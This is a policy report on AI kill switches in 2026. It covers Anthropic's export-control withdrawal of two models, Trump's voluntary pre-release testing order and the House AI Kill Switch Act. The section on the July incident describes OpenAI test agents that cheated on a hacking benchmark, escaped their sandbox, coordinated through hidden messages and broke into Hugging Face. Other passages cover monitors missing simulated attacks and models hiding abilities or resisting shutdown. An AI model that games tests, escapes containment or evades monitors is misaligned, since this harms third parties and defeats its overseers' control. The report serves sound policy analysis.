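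Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) called the effect a "global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic's other models stayed available. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

The shutdown cut off many users who were not suspected of misusing the models. Anthropic described the withdrawn product as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access. CEPA, a think tank focused on relations between Europe and the United States, argued that a measure aimed at cyberattackers had hurt the people who defend against them.

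Withdrawal worked because Anthropic controlled the servers that held the weights. As Rozenshtein points out, anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run a separate copy. Cutting off the developer's customers would not stop a thief who had taken the weights. A developer also cannot retrieve downloaded copies of open-weight models, which Trump's action plan encouraged.

Customers can also switch to a competitor. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that had worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that the United States cannot prevent the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Withdrawing one company's model can still delay the spread of its capabilities when that model is well ahead of the others, but the delay is short if the others are close behind.

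### Cutting power and disabling chips

Cutting off a data centre's electricity seems like the simplest way to shut down an AI system. The building's operator can do it, and an electricity supplier can cut the connection from outside, though backup generators may keep the machines running for some time. This would also stop everything else in the building, and a large cloud data centre may hold the records of many businesses unconnected to the AI system. The data centre's operator may also be a different company from the AI developer. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon, for instance, supplies computing power to Anthropic and is one of its major investors.

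A power cut is therefore most useful against a system that runs on dedicated machines in one known place. If a model runs in several data centres, the authorities would have to find them all and cut their power at about the same time. Some might be abroad, where American officials could not order a shutdown.

A shutdown built into the chips would be more selective in principle. Under a licensing scheme the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, a chip without a valid licence would stop working, wherever it was. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist.

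The owner would lose every other use of the chip too. The think tank acknowledged that current versions would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips contained the mechanism. Chips without it would keep running, so requiring it in new chips would give the government little control at first and more as owners replaced old machines. The requirement would also make the licensing authority extremely powerful and an attractive target for hackers and foreign governments.

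### Gates's objection and the replies

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed much of the talk about kill switches in an interview with NBC's Kristen Welker on 27 September 2026. In remarks that Giella quotes, he said AI systems were not yet seizing computers on their own and resisting shutdown. He thought the discussion showed "how nontechnical various people are".

Gates argued that AI systems could not yet resist being turned off. He also argued that a kill switch does not address the danger that worries him most, people using AI to make biological weapons. "The kill switches alone would not prevent these tragedies," he said, according to Osmonbekov. He wanted the government to require AI developers to monitor their models and keep records that would let authorities see how people were using them.

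His argument about weapons is the stronger of the two. Once a model has helped someone design a dangerous pathogen, turning off the model does not remove the design from that person's hands. A record of the conversations might let the company or the police find the person in time. Anthropic had already adopted a policy with Fable 5 of keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get past the model's safeguards. It acknowledged that the policy had "real costs" with customers, some of whom presumably did not want their data kept.

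The July break-in makes Gates's first argument look weaker. OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to another company's computers, though no one had told them to attack it. But the break-in did not show that people could no longer shut the models down, and OpenAI was able to stop its agent in September. Gates was right that the two abilities together would be much more dangerous than either alone. He was less persuasive in treating the whole discussion as a mistake by people who did not understand the technology, since OpenAI's own engineers were building a shutdown system that autumn.

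Supporters of kill switches reply that the mechanism has to exist before anyone needs it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and co-author of a House bill on the subject, argued that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions such as making financial transactions, and that powerful systems could "go rogue" or resist human intervention. OpenAI gave a similar reason for Control Room, saying that the more powerful models become, the greater the need to be able to stop them quickly.

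Events in 2026 support the case for preparing early. After the July break-in, OpenAI spent weeks redesigning its research systems while much of its work was stopped. In June, Anthropic had to cut off all users because it had not built a way to cut off only some. A company that has prepared can shut down less of its operation, so it has less reason to hesitate.

Neither event proves that a switch would work against a system trying to avoid shutdown. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop such a system. A switch could therefore give false comfort, especially if a law required companies to have one but not to test it.

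Monitoring, the safeguard Gates prefers, also has weaknesses. In one study, Anthropic tested its monitors against 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitors missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic specially designed the attacks, so the figures do not measure how often monitors miss misconduct in ordinary use. They do suggest that monitoring would miss some misconduct, and a company could not shut down a system in response to misconduct it had not detected.

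Giella presents Gates as favouring monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, but the phrase "kill switches alone" is compatible with having both, and OpenAI's system combines them. The disagreement is about what a law should require first. For bioweapons, that should probably be records and monitoring, but a company needs some way to stop an agent that is breaking into computers.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* is harsher in its criticism and treats the idea of a rogue AI seizing air traffic control and the electricity grid as science fiction. Its title is an overstatement, but a compulsory switch could certainly cause harm. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on one model, an intruder or a mistaken official with access to its kill switch could disrupt all of them at once. These risks are much smaller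 for a switch that stops one agent than for one that stops every copy of a popular model.

### Who could order a shutdown

AI companies can stop the models on their own servers whenever they like, but it is much less clear when the government could make them do so. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They link the demand to public alarm over the summer's incidents, citing a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

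Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had promised a year earlier that safety standards would no longer limit innovators, reportedly issued the June order to Anthropic. The order barred foreigners from using the model but did not formally require a shutdown. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. HSF Kramer reports that the company then changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information on users' citizenship. With that information, Anthropic might be able to obey a similar order in future and leave the model running for Americans, which would make export law a much weaker kill switch.

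The justification was disputed from the start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. By his account, the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases. The government did not publish its order or its evidence, so outsiders had no good way to judge between the two accounts.

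The legal basis was also unpublished. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) judges that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity, and the requirement applies immediately. It had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security ties this power to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and finding flaws in software does not obviously fit that description.

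Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but unsettled, and it depends on what exactly the government was controlling. The weights fit export law best, because they are technology that someone could send abroad. Giving them to a foreign employee in California can also count as an export. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and almost none of its users.

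The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers, such as those that help a foreign attacker break into a computer, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

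The broadest theory is that letting a foreigner use the model at all is an export. Rozenshtein doubts this because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented.

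Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from the order, negotiated rather than challenge it in court, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. Legion's lawsuit did put the issue before a court. The government has therefore shown that it can force a model offline at very short notice, but there is no settled legal precedent for doing so.

The June order also does not test whether a president could use emergency, communications or defence-production statutes to order a shutdown. Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers, not to turn off their products. The standing emergency over cyberattacks lets the government block attackers' property, which is different from stopping a model owned by an American company that is not accused of any attack.

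Several of the people closest to the dispute wanted Congress to settle the matter. Rasser (2026) complained in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies, so it fell back on emergency export controls and private pressure. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with independent assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived.

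## The June 2026 order on voluntary testing of frontier models

Seven weeks after the Bartiromo interview, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He told federal agencies to defend their computers against AI-assisted attacks and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models most capable of hacking before release. The order gives nobody the power to stop a release or shut a model down.

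### Three more companies agree to testing

The government had widened its testing a month earlier. On 5 May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST, CAISI would test the companies' models before public release and could assess them again afterwards. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about a model's hacking skills if it refuses to hack.

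CAISI's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, dated from August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. So five leading developers had agreed to government testing before Trump signed the order. NIST attributed the new terms to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the 2025 action plan, and did not mention the interview. NIST expected the tests to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so developers would not have to fix the problems the tests found.

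### The signing that Trump cancelled

On the day of CAISI's announcement, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was considering an executive order on advanced models. The article linked the change in attitude to Mythos and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had caught up with Mythos.

Officials spent weeks negotiating the text, and several agencies wanted to run the testing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a struggle between the Commerce Department, which wanted to keep the work at CAISI, and the intelligence agencies. CAISI's experts may not have had access to the classified information they would need to judge a model's risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos.

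Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, went further than the draft by suggesting that the government might license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so his idea was much closer to a government kill switch than anything Trump later signed. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

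Under the draft that reached Trump, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May.

Trump called it off hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, explaining that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He had made the same point to Bartiromo in April, directly after agreeing that there should be a kill switch, but in May he treated the American lead as a reason to put off a much milder safeguard.

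David Sacks played a large part in the decision. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in late March but still influenced policy. He attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called Trump to object. Kahn cites a Politico story in which Sacks argued that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who were both developing advanced models, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

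Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too. The source called the effort "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a mocking name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe). Tech Policy Press attributes that phrase to Sacks, which goes beyond what Axios reported.

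Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another explanation for the postponement, saying that several chief executives could not attend. That may have contributed, although Kahn reports that some executives were already travelling to Washington. Trump gave his own explanation on the record, and the later changes to the text are consistent with it.

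Trump was also under pressure from supporters who wanted more regulation. That week more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful AI models before release. A Future of Life Institute poll published on 22 May found that 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for strong AI safeguards, so the letter is better evidence than the poll that Trump's supporters were divided.

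### The revised order and its causes

Sacks then helped shape the replacement. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, he secured a review period of 30 days instead of 90 and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. He also got it limited to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council, pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing. Hassett had publicly floated a licensing system only weeks before.

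Trump discussed the text with Sacks and White House staff on 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony. Axios described the cancelled version as stricter, but the main difference seems to have been the length of the review. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the signed order with a leaked draft and found them largely similar apart from the cut in the review period to 30 days.

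The White House was anxious not to look like a regulator. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on social media (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, White House officials wrote that growing AI capabilities raised new cyber and national security considerations, and they presented the order as a continuation of Trump's existing policy. They also repeated Wiles's line about winners and losers, but did not name any model.

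Reporters and analysts linked the order to Mythos. CSIS wrote that the order "has its roots" in the model. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, reported that models such as Mythos had motivated the officials who drafted it. O'Brien and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* gave a similar account.

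None of these accounts cites Trump's remark about a kill switch, and neither the order nor the fact sheet mentions it. O'Brien and CSIS mention the meeting with bank chiefs that had prompted Bartiromo's questions. Mythos therefore probably prompted both the remark and the order, and there is no evidence that one led to the other. Trump's reluctance in May also makes it unlikely that he had been planning the order since April.

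### Defending government computers, hospitals and banks

Much of the order is about ordinary cybersecurity. Section 2 of the order's full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets a 30-day deadline for most of the tasks, which fell on 2 July. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritize defending their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had to issue directives that are binding on civilian federal agencies.

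CISA also had to help community banks, hospitals in rural areas, utilities and other providers of essential services, as well as state and local governments, get better defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. This is the part of the order most closely related to Bartiromo's question about attacks on banks. Other officials had to look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws, and the government's personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

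The main new institution was an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which the Treasury had to form within 30 days with willing AI companies and infrastructure operators. It was to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify reported flaws, and decide which to repair first. Such coordination is useful when many organisations run similar AI tools on the same software. Without it, they may all report the same flaw, and the few people who maintain the software cannot tell which of a thousand reports is urgent.

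Several experts doubted that the Treasury was the right agency. In deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a collection of reactions from the Atlantic Council think tank, Sara Ann Brackett said the government already had a national database of software flaws, which was underfunded and had a historic backlog. She expected a second clearinghouse to add confusion. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren suggested that the Treasury was chosen because the government had substantially cut its cybersecurity workforce and the department might be one of the few places with any capacity left. He also thought that finding flaws was often easier than fixing them, because water plants and school districts struggle to install existing patches.

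The order mentions AI agents only in section 4, on crime. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to access data illegally. He did not ask anyone to build a way to stop the agents themselves.

### How the government decides which models count

In Section 3, which covers the models, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to work with other officials on a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. The benchmark is a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations.

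A model that passes a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order sets no deadline for that decision and gives no figure for the threshold, and officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that a company may not know in advance whether its model is covered.

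Publishing a test of hacking skills could show attackers which techniques the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. But keeping the test secret also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, should assess the models first and leave the final decision to the agencies. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

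Even with a good benchmark, it is hard to define which systems should be tested. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-author, argues that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing can become a powerful cyber tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks, so he would judge the whole system. A narrow definition could leave dangerous systems untested, while a broad one would take up all the time of the few people able to do the testing.

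Once the NSA director has designated a model, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, the government gets access first, then a selected group such as infrastructure companies, and later the public. Many news reports instead described the period as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still be within the terms.

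### A worked example

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 September 2026 and finds that the model can write working attacks on widely used software. The company plans to give the model to selected partners on 1 October and start selling it on 1 November.

The order did not require the company to tell anyone about the model during training, so officials may know nothing about it on 1 September. The company can ask whether the model is covered. If it asks, the NSA can compare the model with the classified threshold, and the director can designate it. The company may then give government testers access to the model for the rest of the month.

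In those weeks officials could learn which programs the model can break into, how much human help it needs, and whether its safeguards hold. They could pass newly found flaws to the clearinghouse so that software makers could start fixing them. They could also help the company choose its first partners, perhaps adding a bank or an electricity supplier. Ferren describes the scheme as an attempt to give defenders such a head start. Raul Brens, another Atlantic Council contributor, doubted that 30 days was enough, since the government had needed about 60 to respond to Mythos.

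If the testers watch the model take over a well-defended copy of a bank's network on 20 September, they can tell the company, warn the banks and ask for a delay, but the order does not let them forbid the release on 1 October. If the company goes ahead and criminals begin to misuse the model in November, the order gives officials no power to make the company withdraw it and no right to keep testing it. They would have to rely on the company's goodwill, its separate agreement with CAISI, or some other law.

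The company could also have declined to take part. Officials might then have learned of the model's abilities in October or November, when everyone else did. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, found no penalty for declining, but suggested that it might put a company at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. That could be a strong incentive to take part for a company that sells mainly to the government, but one that sells mainly to consumers might prefer to launch a month earlier.

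### The clause against licensing

Under section 3(c), the clause that Sacks and Baasch wanted, officials may not read section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Preclearance means a developer must get approval before it acts.

The clause has limited effect. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order alone, and he invoked no statute that might have allowed it. The clause also does not forbid licensing under other laws, because it covers only "this section", and in section 5 Trump preserved agencies' existing legal authority. It could not resolve Sacks's fear about a future administration either, since a later president can revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

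The limits of the clause became obvious on 12 June, when Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either model to any foreigner. The administration had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days earlier, on 2 June. The letter did not legally conflict with that disclaimer, because Lutnick was using export law and not section 3, but this distinction might not reassure a developer deciding whether to trust a voluntary scheme.

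| | The June order | The letter to Anthropic of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Federal agencies; developers only if they choose | Anthropic |
| What is shut off | Nothing | Foreigners' access to two models, and in practice everyone's |
| Who may order it | Nobody | The commerce secretary |
| On what trigger | None for a shutdown; designation by the NSA director opens the way to early testing | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards |
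| With what compulsion | None for developers | A licence requirement under export law, on disputed legal grounds |

Three days after the order, Trump came closer to addressing human control in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency could reasonably take "controllable" to include a way of switching the system off. But the requirement applies only to the government's own AI, so it would not cover an AI agent at a private bank.

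### What the agencies delivered

On 9 July, a week after the first deadline, the Congressional Research Service published an account of the order. It listed the clearinghouse and the other 30-day tasks with their due dates, but did not report that the agencies had completed any of them. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

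A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" of 60 days (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not say what was in the final version or when companies would begin to use it.

On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Staff from the chip maker Nvidia also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order made the benchmark classified but did not require the framework to be secret, so the White House chose not to release it. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether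 to join a scheme they had not seen.

Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that during the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments, with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the finished product but leaves less time to change it.

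The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and expressly does not restrict open models after release. This gap would seem odd to anyone who wants a kill switch, because a warning about an open model can prevent its spread only before release. But the exclusion fits Trump's action plan. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who champions open models, had also met Trump and Lutnick the week before.

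A month later, companies still did not know exactly whom to contact or who would review their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Axios also reported that the White House had not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so they were working largely from memory.

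The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. An incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face is among the clearest cases for an emergency stop, but a scheme built around a developer's planned release date is poorly suited to it, because a model can cause harm before it is released.

The government has said little about who has used the framework. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The White House's claim to have met the deadline therefore rests on its own word and the accounts of companies that saw the document. These show that a framework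 existed, but not how many models have been tested under it.

### A change of course, a way of avoiding rules, or licensing by another name

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a "fundamental shift" from the earlier hands-off approach. Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council thought it might mark a move in federal policy from innovation "at all costs" to innovation "with caution". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to redo what it had dismantled in its first year.

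Others saw very little change. In June, Axios described the order as a way for the White House to put off decisions about new rules. CSIS doubted that the order would change how developers dealt with the government, since most major developers already had agreements with CAISI. Levi and colleagues traced the approach to 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from developers to test their systems before release.

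The second reading is more accurate about developers' obligations, since the order gave AI companies no new duties. But the first reading is right about the administration's priorities. In January 2025 Trump set out a policy of AI dominance that did not mention testing models. By June 2026 he had signed an order that set up a scheme for testing them before release and gave a leading role to the NSA, whose experts know far more about hacking than most civilian officials do.

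A third interpretation, that the scheme was voluntary only in name, gained support over the summer. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that pressure from the administration had led it to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that this restriction and the withdrawal of Fable showed that the order was in practice an involuntary approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later reached the same conclusion. Critics from quite different political camps therefore shared the fear that Sacks had expressed in May.

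They were right that officials could restrict a release without a formal power to do so. It is less clear that the order was responsible. In May, before Trump signed it, Kahn wrote that the White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the framework was still five weeks from its deadline. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the approach better in June as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Such pressure can delay a model for as long as the company complies. OpenAI complied, so the episode did not show what officials could have done if it had refused.

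## The AI Kill Switch Act in the House

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to keep a way to shut down their models and let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. An order under the bill would almost certainly have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in.

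### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet, and left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents responsible ran on an experimental model the company never intended to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

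The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those looked for the answers elsewhere. They exploited flaws in a service that supplied them with software, used it to reach the internet, and left messages there for one another. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they got into its internal systems using passwords and keys found online and flaws they had discovered themselves. A few agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. METR, a research organisation that studied the models' behaviour without payment from OpenAI, also describes a coordinated hack lasting several days (METR, 2026).

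Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it was or whose it was.

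On 19 July, OpenAI discovered through a security alert that agents had taken over part of its own research network. The next day it connected them to the break-in and told Hugging Face. This order of events fits Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), which cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had heard about it.

OpenAI then stopped the tests and began shutting down the experimental model and related models. It reported that all of them were shut down by 23 July, but found another version on 29 July and shut that down too.

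OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, another alert led staff to the agents' activity. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the employees on call said there was no need to stop the test. They could have stopped it, but did not recognise how serious the problem was.

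### What companies would have to build

The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. The incident was therefore not the reason the sponsors, Lieu and Moran, wrote the bill, though it gave them a powerful argument and may have hastened the bill's introduction. The provisions described here come from the 13 July draft.

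The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. Its duties apply to a company that runs such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others through an online service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The duties could therefore apply to a large software company that builds on another developer's model, but would not apply to a company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

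These thresholds could change. The secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the models can do and how companies distribute the weights. A future secretary could use this power to bring many more companies under the law or to leave some out.

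Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the model down altogether.

The bill does not define a complete shutdown or mention stopping a training run. It also does not require regular tests of the switch or specify how quickly it must work, though the secretary could presumably add both requirements in the rule.

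The sponsors also wanted milder measures. Before issuing the rule, the secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the secretary would only have to consider these requirements and could decide not to impose them.

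### When the secretary could order a shutdown

The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means one of the following, outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
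- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second requires anyone to have been harmed. The bill gives a non-exhaustive list of examples of the fourth, including a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

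The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could issue or veto an order. Any action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending a single account to shutting down the model.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would check this by audit or inspection, and the secretary would have to report the order to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report and no limit on how long an order could last.

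A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, so a company could lose its customers before winning its case.

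After a hearing, the secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher fine would be ruinous. For a company a hundred times larger, it would be roughly a seventh of daily revenue, and some executives might think that worth paying to keep a popular model running. For companies that size, the stronger threat is probably a court order, which the secretary could ask the attorney general to seek.

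### Running the July incident through the bill

Suppose the bill had already been law in July, with its rules in force.

OpenAI would probably have been a covered company, since it sells access to its models on a large scale. It is less clear whether the experimental model would have been covered technology. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not give the cost of the computing power behind either model. The bill does not require a model to be on sale to be covered, so a company that sells one expensive model would seem to have the same duties for another that it does not release. OpenAI might argue that the conditions about customers and revenue refer to "such technology", and that the experimental model had no customers or revenue.

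It is harder to decide whether a covered incident occurred. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended, which fits the definition of loss of control. But they did so during a test, ExploitGym, which OpenAI could argue falls under the bill's exclusion for structured testing. The government could answer that the exclusion stops applying when a model leaves the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. The government's argument fits the bill's purpose better, but the bill does not define "other structured testing," which helps OpenAI. The incident does not appear to qualify on the basis of deaths or damage, because nothing the companies disclosed suggests ten deaths or losses of $100 million.

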